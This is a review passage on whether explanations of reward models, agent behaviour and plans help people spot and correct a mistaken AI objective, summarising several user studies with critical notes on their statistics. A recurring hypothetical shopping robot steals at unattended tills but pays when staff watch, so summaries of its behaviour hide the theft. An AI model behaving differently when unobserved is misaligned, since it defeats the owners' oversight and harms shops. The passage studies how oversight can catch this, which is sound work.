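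Other researchers look inside the network. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) traces scores back to features that people can interpret. *reward-lens* (2026) adapts tools for analysing language models to reward models, and validates them on about 695 pairs of answers for each of two reward models. Such checks can show whether an explanation fits the reward model, but not whether it would help people spot a bad preference. For learned rewards outside language models, *Explaining Learned Reward Functions With Counterfactual Trajectories* describes explanations that compare two courses of action and the reward each receives. It tests these explanations on another model standing in for a human.

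No published study appears to have shown people an explanation of a language model's reward model and measured how often they noticed that it rewarded the wrong thing. Recent studies with people have mostly measured other outcomes. *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* (2025) asks people to identify an agent's goal. Merker and colleagues test whether explanations help people teach a robot a better reward, as does *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026).

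Such a study would have to distinguish mistakes in the reward model from mistakes in the description. If a description says that a reward model favours flattery, a reader may reject the model, but the description may be false. A description that fails He and colleagues' checks isn't necessarily false, because the rewriting may have changed something else in the answer. Still, more than half of the descriptions failed, so a reader who objected to everything that sounded bad would sometimes reject a reward model for a preference it doesn't have. A reassuring description could be just as wrong, and readers would have less reason to question it.

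## Can people work out an agent's goal from its behaviour?

People may be able to work out an agent's goal by watching a recording of what it did, without relying on a description of its reward that could be false. In *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, Towers, Du and colleagues (2025) tested this by having people pick an agent's goal from a list. They note that earlier researchers mainly asked people to predict an agent's next action, though some had people choose the better of two agents or find the faulty one.

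### Four goals in Ms. Pacman

In the arcade game Ms. Pacman, the player eats dots in a maze while ghosts give chase. Eating an energy pill turns the ghosts blue for a while, and the player can then eat them too. Towers and colleagues trained one agent on each of four rewards:

| Goal | Reward |
| --- | --- |
| Eat dots | +1 for each dot |
| Eat energy pills and ghosts | +1 for each pill and each blue ghost |
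| Survive | +0.5 for each time step alive |
| Lose a life | −0.5 for each time step alive |

They recruited 100 people online. In each question, people saw a picture of the game with an explanation of one agent's behaviour at that point, and chose the agent's goal from the four. Everyone answered four questions with each of four kinds of explanation:

- a video of the agent playing on from a similar moment in its training
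- a chart and text giving the rewards the agent expected over the next 40 steps
- a sentence describing the agent's next action
- a saliency map highlighting the parts of the screen that most influenced that action

| Explanation | Correct answers | People with at least 3 of 4 right | Answers given confidently | Correct among confident answers | Rated understanding (1–5) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
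| Video | 53.0% | 44 | 68% | 57% | 3.56 |
| Expected rewards | 34.9% | 9 | 45% | 37% | 3.01 |
| Next action | 28.7% | 8 | 55% | 28% | 3.50 |
| Saliency map | 22.5% | 5 | 47% | 24% | 3.23 |

People who guessed would get 25% of answers right on average, and about 5 in 100 of them would get at least three right. People did clearly better than guessing for every goal only when they watched the video.

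The study had no group without explanations, but each picture appeared with explanations of all four agents. The picture alone therefore didn't indicate the goal, and 25% is a fair estimate of people's accuracy without explanations. A more informative comparison would be with people who watched each agent play for a few minutes. The most successful explanation was footage of the agent playing, so the study doesn't show that explaining an agent works better than watching it.

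### Where the answers went wrong

With video, people often confused goals that lead to similar play. When the agent was trying to eat dots, 46 of 100 answers were "eat energy pills and ghosts" and only 41 were right. When the agent was trying to lose a life, 45 answers were right, 28 were "eat energy pills and ghosts" and 21 were "survive". These mistakes are understandable, because an agent that runs towards a ghost may be hunting it, and one that dies quickly may be trying to survive but playing badly.

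People shown expected rewards identified "lose a life" 50.5% of the time, but averaged only about 30% on the other three goals. "Lose a life" was the only goal with negative rewards, so people could identify it from the minus sign alone, though about half of the answers were still wrong. Towers and colleagues could have removed this clue by encoding much the same goal as a bonus for each life lost.

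With descriptions of the next action, people correctly identified "survive" 46.5% of the time, but much of this apparent success came from a general readiness to give that answer. They chose "survive" in 144 of all 400 answers with this kind of explanation, including about a third of those where it was wrong. Towers and colleagues suspect that people would rather believe an agent is trying to survive or eat dots than trying to die. Such a preference would help to hide a perverse goal, although people chose "eat energy pills and ghosts" even less often than "lose a life".

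With saliency maps, the most popular answer was wrong for every goal. For "lose a life", people most often chose "eat dots". Towers and colleagues suggest that, for a given goal, the neural network relies on different objects from the ones people think matter. They may be right, but if everyone had guessed, the most popular answer would still have been wrong for all four goals about a third of the time. The maps clearly didn't help, but they may not have misled people consistently.

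People were often confident in wrong answers. Across all four kinds of explanation, they were confident or very confident in 54% of their answers, and 62% of these were wrong. Confidence was somewhat informative with video, where accuracy rose from 31% of "unconfident" answers to 60% of "very confident" ones. With next-action descriptions, it is safer to conclude that confidence was not a useful guide to accuracy. Towers and colleagues report that accuracy fell as confidence rose, but the fall depends on the two ends of the scale. Accuracy was 56% for "very unconfident", which people chose only nine times, and 21% for "very confident", which they chose 48 times. It stayed at 29% or 30% from "unconfident" to "confident".

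Towers and colleagues also write that the explanations caused people to overestimate their ability to predict goals. The evidence doesn't establish this, since people might have been just as overconfident without the explanations.

### Choosing which moments to show

An agent can play for hours, so somebody has to choose the clips. Amir and Amir (2018), in *HIGHLIGHTS*, score each situation s by its importance:

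I(s) = max Q(s, a) − min Q(s, a)

A situation is important if the total future reward the agent expects (Q) is much higher for its best action than for its worst, as when a ghost is close. The program ran 50 games and kept five clips of 40 steps each around the most important moments. In a second version, a new clip could replace only the most similar existing clip, so the summary covered more varied situations.

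Participants watched clips of two of three Pacman agents and chose one to play on their behalf, earning 10 cents each time they chose the better agent. The three agents had trained for 200, 400 and 2,000 games and averaged 2,262, 2,732 and 3,826 points. In a first experiment with 40 people, the odds of choosing the better agent were 2.4 times as high with highlights as with random clips. For example, if people chose correctly 60% of the time with random clips, they would choose correctly about 78% of the time with highlights. In a second experiment with 48 people, the odds were 3.1 times as high with ordinary highlights and 5.2 times as high with the more varied highlights.

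Clips from the start of a game were much worse than highlights. They were especially misleading about the best agent, apparently because it took early risks that made it look reckless. Here too, people weren't reliably more confident when they were more accurate. In one comparison, they chose the better agent more often with highlights than with random clips, but were no more confident. Amir and Amir suggest that people who see a short summary don't know what it leaves out.

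Huang, Bhatia and colleagues (2018), in *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States*, used a similar measure. They call a situation critical if the best action is much better than the average action:

max Q(s, a) − average Q(s, a) > t

where t is a threshold. They first studied how people react to different errors, using the table-tennis game Pong. They divided 72 people into six groups. One group learned only that the agent won 95% of its games, and each of the others saw a hand-made set of situations that the agent supposedly considered critical. Participants then said whether they would take control from it in six situations.

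When the set showed the agent making a wrong move, people trusted it significantly less and took control more often. When the set left out a situation that should have been critical, their trust did not fall significantly, and they were only slightly more willing to take control. With about 12 people in each group, the study could have missed a moderate effect. Nearly half of the people who had seen only correct behaviour also took control in a critical situation, which is a high false alarm rate.

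When an agent has learned a rule with a missing or unnecessary condition, the only sign can be a situation left out of the summary of its behaviour. If the shopping robot has learned that paying matters only when staff are watching, a summary of its critical moments may never show it at an unattended till. Its owner would have to notice the omission.

In their main study, Huang and colleagues had 60 people judge two driving programs in a simulator, one trained for 10,000 rounds and the other for 3,000. Both crashed about equally often, but the less trained program failed in a few simple traffic situations. Some participants saw ten critical situations from each program. The researchers chose these by running the program for 10,000 steps, taking the most critical tenth, sorting these situations into ten groups by similarity, and picking the most critical one from each group. Other participants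 saw a minute of continuous driving or a random selection of situations.

Only the people who had seen critical situations took control significantly more often from the worse program than from the better one (p = .001). They also took control from both programs less often than other participants did. Seeing critical situations therefore seems to have helped people tell the programs apart and made them more willing to trust both.

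The two agents in each of these comparisons had the same reward and differed only in how well they had learned to earn it. Asking people to choose between them therefore tests whether people can recognise skill, but not whether they would notice a skilful agent pursuing the wrong goal.

### When the agent decides what matters

Both measures of importance use the agent's own estimates, which creates a problem if its objective is wrong. Suppose the shopping robot treats breaking its norm as a loss of 110 points, gains 10 points for bringing home everything on the list and gains 5 points if it leaves an item behind. It doesn't have enough money for the whole list. Under the learned norm, with its clause about staff, its estimates are:

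| Situation | Leave one item behind | Take everything | Importance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Staff watching | 5 | −100 | 105 |
| Till unattended | 5 | 10 | 5 |

Under the intended norm, both situations would have an importance of 105. Because the robot has learned the wrong norm, its highlights would probably show it behaving honestly in front of staff and leave out the theft. Amir and Amir recognise that poorly trained agents may also fail to identify the moments people would consider important, and suggest combining the judgments of several agents. This would help less if all the agents had learned the same mistake from the same demonstrations.

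### Pictures of what would change the agent's mind

A counterfactual state is a picture of a game, altered as little as possible so that the agent would act differently. If an agent turns left, but would turn right in an altered picture with one ghost fewer, the ghost was probably the reason it turned left. *Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning* (Olson, Khanna and colleagues, 2021) tested whether such pictures help people find a flawed agent in Space Invaders, where a ship shoots at advancing aliens.

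One of the two agents could not see its own ship. The researchers chose this flaw because people could not spot it by watching, and both agents scored about equally well. They told 60 people that one agent had faulty sensors. After watching each agent play a full game, participants said which one was flawed and whether it was blind to the aliens, the bullets, the ship or the barriers. They then examined 20 screenshots with explanations, ten for each agent, and ticked the objects that the agent seemed to pay attention to. Finally, they saw a chart of their ticks and answered the original questions again.

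Half of the participants saw counterfactual states generated by a neural network. The other half saw real frames from the game. A program chose each real frame by searching 25 million frames for the one that the agent represented most similarly to the original frame but in which it had acted differently.

| Result | Generated pictures (30 people) | Real frames (30 people) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Found the flawed agent after the videos | 57% | 63% |
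| Found the flawed agent after the explanations | 90% | 47% |
| Named the flaw after the videos | 0% | 0% |
| Named the flaw after the explanations | 60% | 17% |

No group in the study answered twice without explanations. But both groups had the same practice and the same kind of chart, so the practice and charts can't explain the gap between 90% and 47%. The fall from 63% to 47% could easily be due to chance (p = .14). Olson and colleagues write that both kinds of picture significantly improved identification of the flawed agent, which contradicts their counts for the real frames.

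The researchers chose the examples by rule rather than by hand. They selected screenshots according to how strongly the agent preferred some actions over others, and kept them at least ten steps apart. For the generated pictures, they used the alternative action that required the largest change in the agent's internal representation of the scene. However, they set the network to make more visible changes for the flawed agent, which may have made its pictures stand out.

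The flawed agent's ship never moved in the generated pictures, which was a strong clue that the agent ignored it. A wrong goal may not produce such a clue, since an agent trying to lose a life has to track the ghosts as carefully as one trying to avoid them.

In *GANterfactual-RL*, Huber, Demmler and colleagues (2023) used three Pacman agents with different rewards. One earned the game's normal points, which are highest for eating blue ghosts. Another earned points only for energy pills, and the third earned a point for every step in which ghosts did not kill it. For each agent, people saw five moments, along with the agent's actions, chosen by the version of Amir and Amir's method that selects more varied moments. They then picked up to two objects from a list of six that mattered most to the agent's strategy. They scored a point if they picked the right object and no wrong one, and picking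 Pacman did not affect the score.

| Group | People analysed | Average score out of 3 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No counterfactuals | 30 | 0.80 |
| Counterfactuals made with Olson and colleagues' method | 28 | 1.18 |
| Counterfactuals made with the new method | 23 | 1.65 |

People who saw the new method's counterfactuals did significantly better than those who saw none (p = .001). Each group started with 30 people, but the researchers excluded some, including those who never looked at the counterfactuals. This rule could not apply to the group that had none, so the exclusions may have removed more careless participants from the other groups. People seem to have learned something about the agents even though the pictures were often wrong. When Huber and colleagues showed the altered pictures to the three agents, the new method's pictures produced the intended action only 46% to 59% of the time.

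Participants then chose which agent they would send to score points and which to survive longest. Counterfactuals made no significant difference to these choices. Huber and colleagues point out that choosing well requires knowing both an agent's strategy and what that strategy will achieve in the game. The agent that feared ghosts survived about nine times as long as the one trained on normal points (6,490 steps against 708) but scored less than half as much, while many people assume that an agent that survives longer will score more. The experts who wrote rewards for the hungry-and-thirsty agent had a similar difficulty.

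### When the right and wrong goals look the same

Behaviour reveals a wrong goal only in situations where the right goal would lead to different behaviour. Suppose that on one trip in 200, the shopping robot is short of money and the till is unattended. Someone who watches five randomly chosen trips has about a 2.5% chance of seeing a theft. Watching 100 trips raises the chance to only 39%:

1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.39

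A counterfactual could do better, because it can show a situation that never occurred, such as the same trip without the staff. But someone has to think to ask what would make the robot take the item, and the altered scene has to be accurate.

Comparing agents could also help. *I Don't Think So* (2021) notes that highlights of two agents may look alike even if one agent is far better, because both act alike in the moments shown. It proposes summarising their disagreements instead. If two robots learned different norms from the same shoppers, this method could direct the owner's attention to the unattended till. It would find no disagreement there if both had learned the clause about staff.

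The best choice of clips also depends on how people draw conclusions from them. Huang, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Enabling Robots to Communicate their Objectives*, model how a person would infer a robot's objective from its behaviour, allowing for people being less exact than an algorithm. They then choose the examples that should tell the person most. Lage, Lifschitz and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring Computational User Models for Agent Policy Summarization*, found that people sometimes infer a goal and work out what follows from it, and sometimes expect the agent to repeat what it did in similar situations. In some cases, people did better when the clips were chosen to match their way of reasoning. An owner who expects repetition and sees the robot pay at several staffed tills will assume that it pays at every till.

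### A goal that nobody listed

The participants in the Ms. Pacman study knew that "lose a life" was one of four possible goals, which made it much easier to identify. Suppose an agent with this goal is ten times as likely to produce a particular clip as an agent with any of the others. If all four goals start out equally likely, the clip raises the probability that the agent is trying to lose a life to 10/13, or 77%. If the viewer instead has no list and thinks that only one agent in 1,000 would have such a goal, the same clip raises the probability to only about 1%, and it is more sensible to conclude that the agent plays badly.

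Choosing from a list also lets people succeed by elimination or by matching superficial details. *Local Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes a survey in which people decide whether an explanation belongs to a Pacman agent that hunts the ghost or one that eats the food, so guessing would be right half the time. In *From Actions to Words* (2025), participants read a text summary or watch highlights, then pick the matching agent from three short videos. One of the three agents acts at random, and people could recognise its erratic movements without thinking about goals.

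Olson and colleagues' participants knew that exactly one of the two agents had a malfunction, and they chose the malfunction from four possibilities. A robot's owner usually has no such warning and may not be looking for a fault. The tank game in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* comes closer, because nobody had listed the agent's "paranoia" as a possible fault. Few participants mentioned it.

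## Do explanations of plans help people find what went wrong?

A robot's owner who isn't looking for a fault may still notice the robot doing something odd and ask about it. Explainable planning is research on how to answer such questions. A planner is a program that works out a whole sequence of actions in advance, using a model of the world, a goal and a measure of cost. People usually want to know why it chose this plan over another, and the answer may cite a goal, a cost, a constraint or a fact they didn't know.

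### Why didn't the truck use the bridge?

In an example adapted from *How Humans Explain the Difference in the Quality of Plans* (Krarup, Coles and colleagues, 2026), a planner has to get meat from a depot to a butcher. Driving over a bridge takes 20 minutes, and going round by the grocer's takes 25. The planner sends a large truck by the longer route. When the manager asks why the truck didn't use the bridge, the planner's explanation is that the truck exceeds the bridge's weight limit.

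One way to generate this answer is model reconciliation, which looks for differences between the planner's model and what the person believes. Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2017), in *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, treat an explanation as a set of changes to the person's model that makes the planner's plan the best one available. In the updated model:

cost of the planner's plan = lowest cost of any plan

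In the manager's original model, the plan takes 25 minutes and the best alternative takes 20. Once the manager knows about the weight limit, this truck can't use the bridge, so 25 minutes is the best possible time. The planner can keep the explanation short by searching for the smallest set of changes to the manager's model that makes the plan the best one. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024) notes that the method assumes a perfectly rational person, who will work out the best plan from the new facts without mistakes.

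A planner can also solve the problem again with the person's alternative as a requirement. *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions* (Krarup, Krivic and colleagues, 2021) presents a system that does this and shows the two plans side by side. If the meat has to go over the bridge, the planner must switch to a smaller truck. The new plan might take longer because the small truck is across town. If it takes only 20 minutes, the first plan was not the best. Planners sometimes miss the best plan because it can be very hard to find. In a test of the system with randomly generated questions, one question led to a plan that took about 171 units of time instead of 256.

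A contrastive question can therefore expose a poor plan. It can also expose a faulty model, for example if the manager knows that engineers have strengthened the bridge and removed the limit. A wrong goal is harder to expose this way. Suppose the manager cares mostly about keeping the meat cold, but the planner has learned to minimise driving time. The planner will compare the two plans by their driving times, and the plan the manager should prefer may look worse.

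Model reconciliation could do better here, because the person's model includes beliefs about what the system is trying to do. Suppose the shopping robot takes an item from an unattended shop without paying. Its owner believes it will never leave with unpaid goods, and the theft becomes its best plan in the owner's model only if "while staff are watching" is added to that belief. The robot would have to state this clause, which never came up when it justified itself by citing norms. The owner could accept the explanation as an accurate description of the robot and be appalled by it. But the robot would need to know what its owner believes, and *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable AI Planning and Decision Making* (2020) points out that the original method assumes this knowledge. The method would also give no explanation on trips when staff are present, because the robot's plan is already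 the best one in its owner's model.

### Judging and improving plans

A second paper by Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues, *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (2018), tested the method in a game about a search-and-rescue robot. The 27 participants played commanders whose maps might be out of date. For each of 12 maps, they saw the robot's route and judged whether it was the best one or merely one that would work. They could ask for an explanation, which marked differences between their map and the robot's. They earned 50 points for a right answer, lost 20 for a wrong one and lost 5 for an explanation.

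Participants who asked for explanations mostly answered correctly. On a few maps, some explanations proved only that the route would work, and people usually recognised this too. But they were judging the plan, not the model behind it. The robot's map was always accurate, so someone who believed everything the robot reported would have done well. Participants had been told that they would lose 400 points for approving an impossible route, but the game contained none. Chakraborti and colleagues also report accuracy only for people who asked for explanations, so there is no baseline. *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* (2026) cites evidence that model reconciliation is a natural and effective way to explain plans. This experiment supports that for good plans based on accurate maps, but it can't show whether people would notice that a robot's map was wrong.

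In a separate experiment, 22 people wrote the explanations themselves. Those with no instruction to be brief mostly listed every difference between the maps, while those told to use as little information as possible mostly listed only what the plan required. Brevity is a drawback if the robot's map contains errors, because a short explanation leaves out any error that doesn't affect the current plan.

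Krarup and colleagues first studied what people ask about plans. Fifteen people watched videos of plans from three scenarios and asked 168 questions, about 90% of them contrastive. The most common question, asked 75 times, was why the plan included a particular action at all. In a second study, 20 volunteers imagined working in a warehouse and questioned a plan until they were satisfied. Ten saw the original and alternative plans with the differences and costs highlighted, and ten saw the same plans without highlighting. The median satisfaction rating was 4 out of 5 with highlighting and 3 without. The reported p value of about one in ten million is too small for a t of 5.57 with 20 people, so the analysis seems to have treated each rating as coming from a different person.

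These volunteers judged the explanations and did not have to say whether the plan, the model or the goal was right. The method assumes that the person and the planner agree on the goal, but lets them differ over preferences and how to measure a plan's cost. A learned objective could easily be wrong about either, but the study included no such mistake.

In *Evaluating Plan-Property Dependencies*, Eifler, Brandao and colleagues (2022) measured people's performance instead of their satisfaction. In one of the three tasks, participants planned a parent's afternoon around 13 wishes, such as getting a child to a music lesson, that could not all be met. They chose which wishes to insist on, the planner produced a plan, and they tried again. Half of them could also ask why a plan left out a wish. The planner answered from a list of minimal conflicts, which are sets of wishes that can't all be met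 together but can be if any one is dropped. For example, it might answer that taking a friend to the sports centre would mean giving up the music lesson. If there was no conflict, it answered that the plan could include the wish, so participants learned that the plan could be improved.

Each wish was worth a fixed number of points, and participants earned a bonus for high totals. Each task had 100 participants. In the family task, those who could ask questions did significantly better throughout. They did significantly better from 15 minutes onwards in a task about delivering packages, but not in a task about a Mars rover. People still rated the explanations about 6 out of 7 for helpfulness in all three tasks. Eifler and colleagues excluded anyone who could ask questions but asked none, which may have left more diligent people in that group.

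These participants had to judge how well a plan served a goal the researchers had given them. Neither the planner nor its explanations took the points into account, according to *Plan-Property Dependencies are Useful*, Eifler, Brandao and colleagues' account of a smaller version of the study. This resembles supervising a system with an incomplete objective, except that participants knew from the start that they had to supply the missing part. Some also wanted to check the planner's model of the world. When people who had received no explanations commented on what they would have liked to ask, 14% of their comments concerned how that world worked, such as whether someone could leave a guitar at the music lesson.

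### What a shorter answer leaves out

Winikoff (2026), in *Contrastive Explanations of BDI Agents*, compared full explanations, contrastive explanations and none at all, for agents built on beliefs, desires and intentions. Such an agent has a tree of goals and ways to achieve them, and it chooses between them according to what it believes and prefers. In one of Winikoff's examples, an agent fetches its own staff card to get coffee from the office kitchen. A full answer to "why did you get your own card?" has six parts:

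- it wants kitchen coffee
- it has its own card
- a staff card is available
- Ann, who has a coffee machine, is not in her office
- it prefers its own card to a colleague's
- it prefers kitchen coffee to coffee from a shop

If someone asks why it didn't get a colleague's card instead, it says only that it has its own card and prefers to use that one.

Participants in the experiment read three scenarios about a robot making pancakes and three about a search-and-rescue drone. Winikoff analysed 104 of the 161 responses, excluding people who failed attention checks or gave inconsistent trust ratings. This left about 35 people in each group.

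| Outcome | Contrastive compared with full | Compared with no explanation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Trust in the system (1–5) | Higher for the robot (median 3.5 against 3.0) and the drone (3.67 against 3.17) | No significant difference for either kind |
| Belief that they understood the system | Higher in one of six scenarios | Not measured |
| Confidence that the system did what it should | Higher in two of six scenarios | Lower with full explanations in two of six; no significant difference with contrastive ones |

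The result for understanding is weak because six tests would produce at least one such difference by chance about a quarter of the time. The result for confidence surprised Winikoff, who had expected explanations to increase confidence and suggests that long or complicated ones may reduce it.

Winikoff describes the systems as trustworthy, and the study had no planted mistakes, so lower confidence looks like a drawback, similar to a higher false alarm rate. But full explanations might also have usefully made people more willing to object if a system had acted wrongly. Participants did not have to judge the agents' goals separately from their actions.

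Contrastive answers are shorter because they omit what the two alternatives share, including any common goal. In the card example, the contrastive answer never mentions coffee. If the agent's owner had wanted tea, only the full answer would have revealed the mistake. Contrastive answers, which earned more trust, can therefore make a wrong goal harder to notice.

### Diagnosing a known failure

Explanations helped much more in an experiment reported in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (Singh, Alabdulkarim and colleagues, 2025). The researchers trained agents to make coffee in a simple game world, with ingredients such as lava so that common sense would be of little use. They kept the layout the same during training and afterwards moved, blocked or removed an object, and the agents made mistakes.

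All 70 participants watched a video of each failure and saw four snapshots from it. The 37 people in the explanation group also saw a picture beside each snapshot showing what the agent would have needed to see to act correctly. Singh and colleagues produced these pictures with a network trained to predict the situation before an action from the action's result. Participants then chose an object from one list of four and what had happened to it from another list of four, so a random guess had a 1 in 16 chance of being right.

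| What had changed | Correct with explanations (37 people) | Correct without (33 people) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| An object the task didn't need was missing | 27% | 3% |
| A necessary object had moved | 86% | 33% |
| Something blocked a necessary object | 62% | 27% |
| A necessary object was missing | 84% | 42% |
| All four | 65% | 27% |

All four differences were statistically significant, and people with explanations took no longer on average. In the hardest case, the agent had come to depend on something irrelevant to its task, which makes this case the most like a norm with an extra condition. Nearly three-quarters of participants missed this dependence even with explanations.

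The explanation group also reported more trust (p ≈ .034), although every video showed an agent failing. Some may have been rating the error reports instead of the agent, since one trust statement was about being wary of "the tool".

In this experiment, the agents had the right goal but wrong expectations about the world. Participants knew that each agent had failed and only had to find out why. The method also requires someone to know that the agent failed, because it works backwards from the action the agent should have taken. The researchers supplied that action and made sure that one of the snapshots showed the moment the agent went wrong.

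### Who suspects a plan that looks fine?

None of these experiments tested whether people would suspect a wrong goal without a warning. To find such a fault, a person first has to suspect that something is wrong and then trace the cause. If people questioned one faulty plan in ten, and found the cause as often as Singh and colleagues' participants did, they would find 6.5% of the faults with explanations and 2.7% without. If they questioned one in five, they would find 13% with explanations. That gain of 6.5 percentage points is larger than the 3.8 points that explanations added when people questioned one in ten.

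An explanation that people have to request cannot make them suspicious in the first place. Krarup and colleagues write that people need explanations when a plan doesn't match what they expect, but a plan based on a wrong goal can match perfectly well, like the shopping robot's honest trips in front of staff. Warnings may help. In the rescue game, people asked for an explanation about a third of the time even when the route was the best one on their own map. Chakraborti and colleagues attribute this to the scoring, which encouraged caution. But such caution also leads people to spend time checking plans that are fine.

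Whether explanations help people find a mistake also depends on what people ask. Krarup and colleagues describe a project to automate drilling in which users at first asked mainly about the planner's model, to make sure that it was correct. As they came to trust the model, they asked more about particular actions and alternatives. A wrong assumption they had missed earlier would then have been harder to find, because most of their later questions assumed the model was correct.

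## Do explanations help people correct a mistaken objective?

Correcting a mistaken objective is a different task from detecting the mistake. A robot can look for gaps in what it has learned, point one out to its owner and ask for help. The owner can then supply the missing information without having noticed that anything was wrong. Someone can also detect a mistake but fail to correct it, because their new demonstrations don't improve the objective.

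### Finding a neglected feature

Merker and colleagues designed a system for cases like the coffee cup, where a robot can't tell whether its teacher didn't care about the laptop or forgot about it. The system looks for features that vary widely across the demonstrations. A teacher who cares about keeping the cup upright will do so on every trip, but if they aren't thinking about the laptop, they may carry the cup within 10 centimetres of it on one trip and 60 on the next.

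How much variation counts as wide depends on the feature. Merker and colleagues therefore simulated demonstrators who pursued some features and ignored others, and recorded how much each feature varied in either case. The system compares the real demonstrations with these records and works out which set of features the teacher most probably neglected:

P(set | observed variation) ∝ P(set) × P(variation in feature 1 | set) × … × P(variation in feature k | set)

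A language model first filters out features that most people wouldn't consider important for the task, such as the distance to a fork. The robot then says it is uncertain how to handle a particular feature and asks for new demonstrations that focus on it.

When the robot learns from the new demonstrations, it relies on them mainly for the feature it named, and on the original ones mainly for everything else. Invented figures show why this weighting matters. Suppose ten original routes pass the laptop at an average distance of 30 centimetres, about what chance would produce, and three new ones pass it at 60. If the robot pools them all, the average is:

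(10 × 30 + 3 × 60) / 13 ≈ 37

It would conclude that the teacher has only a slight preference for keeping away from the laptop, although the three new routes alone suggest a strong one.

### Twelve teachers and a real robot

In simulations, the robot usually learned better rewards this way than by asking about features at random. Merker and colleagues then tested the explanations on 12 people, who guided a real robot arm by hand to show it how to carry a mug across a table. The participants knew that the robot should keep the mug upright and close to the table, and stay away from electronics and people. Each person taught the robot under all three conditions below, in varying order. In each condition, they gave three demonstrations with distance from people as the neglected feature and three with distance from a laptop.

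| What the robot did before asking for demonstrations | Average change in normalised reward |
| --- | --- |
| Gave no further information | −0.018 |
| Carried the mug as its current objective suggested | −0.016 |
| Named the feature it was uncertain about | +0.021 |

Merker and colleagues calculated these figures by adding each person's demonstrations to a fixed initial set, learning a reward from the combined set, and using the true objective to score the routes that reward favoured. The scores are scaled by the range between the worst and best available routes, so the gain was about 2% of that range. The explanation did significantly better than either alternative (p < .001), and with both alternatives the extra demonstrations made the learned objective slightly worse.

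However, this comparison varied both the explanation and the robot's special weighting. The robot applied the weighting only after it had named a feature, because only then was there reason to assume what people were concentrating on. When Merker and colleagues removed the weighting from the explanation condition, the change in reward fell from +0.021 to −0.017, about the same as in the other two conditions. When they applied the weighting in all three conditions, the explanation still tended to do better, but the differences were not significant (all p ≥ .183). With only 12 people, the experiment could easily have missed a real advantage. But much of the measured benefit seems to come from how the robot interpreted the demonstrations, and less from people giving better ones.

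The demonstrations did change somewhat. When the robot named a feature, people became less consistent about the other features, as expected if they were concentrating on the named one. They also became less consistent with one another about the named feature. Some took the robot's uncertainty about the laptop as a request to show a safe working distance, and moved closer to the laptop than they had in the other conditions. Others stayed as far away as they could. The robot used a fixed sentence that named the feature it was uncertain about but left out what it had learned about that feature, so a robot that had learned to approach laptops would have used the same words as one that had learned to ignore them.

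### Knowing where the gap is

The condition in which people watched the robot first comes closest to testing detection. Merker and colleagues asked these participants to focus on whatever the robot didn't seem to understand. The participants knew all four objectives and had been told that the robot was bad at the task, but they often emphasised the wrong feature. People who received an explanation overwhelmingly reported emphasising the right one. People therefore seem able to act on a gap once someone points it out, but often can't identify it from one example of the robot's behaviour.

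Nevertheless, five participants preferred to watch the robot first, five preferred the explanation and two preferred no guidance. One person who liked watching found it easier to make a small change to a route the robot had already shown. Average workload scores were similar, at 25.6 with the explanation, 28.1 without guidance and 28.3 after watching the robot.

The explanation always named the right feature, because the researchers had chosen which one to neglect. If the robot named the wrong one, people might carefully demonstrate a feature it had already learned and fail to teach the one it was missing. The researchers also told participants all four objectives and reminded them before each condition, so participants were unlikely to forget one, and such forgetting is a main reason for the problem. Participants never had to decide whether the robot's objective was acceptable, before or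 after their demonstrations. The experiment therefore tests whether people can help fill a gap that the robot has already identified.

The robot would also miss some gaps. In the shopping robot's demonstrations, every shopper pays, so the system would find no variation in whether people leave with unpaid goods. It would correctly infer that shoppers care about paying, but nothing in the demonstrations would prompt it to ask whether they would still pay if the staff were away.

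Merker and colleagues describe work by Peng and colleagues (2023) as the closest to their own. Peng and colleagues' system diagnoses a robot's failures and prompts people for corrections, using counterfactual demonstrations to help them identify which features matter. For example, a robot that has failed to fetch a blue mug might show that it would have fetched a red one, and its owner could reply that the colour is irrelevant. This could reveal that the robot depends on the wrong feature, but in this example the owner already knows that the robot has failed.

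### Questions that show what a robot has learned

Habibian, Jonnavittula and Losey (2021), in *Here's What I've Learned*, left more of the diagnosis to people. Their robot learns by showing a person two ways of doing a task and asking which they prefer. The questions that teach the robot most can mislead the person. For example, a robot putting away dishes may have learned to stack them but not how high to carry them. The most informative question might compare carrying them low and stacking them with carrying them high and leaving them unstacked. A person seeing this would think the robot was unsure about both the height and the stacking.

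Habibian and colleagues assume that people treat whatever differs between the two options as unsettled, and whatever stays the same as something the robot has learned. Their robot chooses the question with the highest value of:

information the robot expects to gain + λ × probability that the person would assign to what the robot has actually learned

The number λ sets the balance between learning and showing. A robot pursuing both aims might stack the dishes in each option, but carry them low throughout in one and start high in the other.

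In an online test, 50 people watched a robot arm ask questions designed only to show what it had learned, then rated how well it understood three preferences: the height of its hand, its distance from a ball and whether it should finish above a bowl. They correctly rated it as less sure of the preferences it hadn't learned (p < .001). A second survey of 50 people found no significant difference between questions that covered all the preferences at once and questions that covered them one at a time.

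Ten people then taught a real robot three tasks, using both the combined method and questions chosen only to be informative. They found the combined method's questions easier to answer and more revealing. But there was no significant difference in how well they thought the robot's final behaviour matched their preferences (p = .23), so there was no sign that clearer questions gave the robot a better objective.

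In the most relevant experiment, ten more people taught the robot which cup to pick up, which shelf to put it on and whether to place it at the front or back. The experimenters deliberately kept the robot from learning which cup to pick up, whatever people answered. After 12 questions, people rated from 1 to 7 how well it had learned each preference. With the combined method, they recognised that it had learned the other two preferences but not the cup. When it asked questions only to gain information, they were unsure about all three. The difference between the methods was significant for every preference (p < .001).

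This study is small, but it comes close to a good detection test. Every participant used both kinds of question. With the combined method, they rated the robot lower on the cup and higher on the rest, so neither general doubt nor a general tendency to approve can explain the better result.

But the robot was uncertain about the cup, and its questions were designed to show this uncertainty. A robot may instead be confident in a mistaken objective. If the robot were sure that it should pick up the wrong cup, both options in a question would tend to show it doing so, and many people would probably notice. The shopping robot's error would be harder to see, because both options might show it paying at a staffed till.

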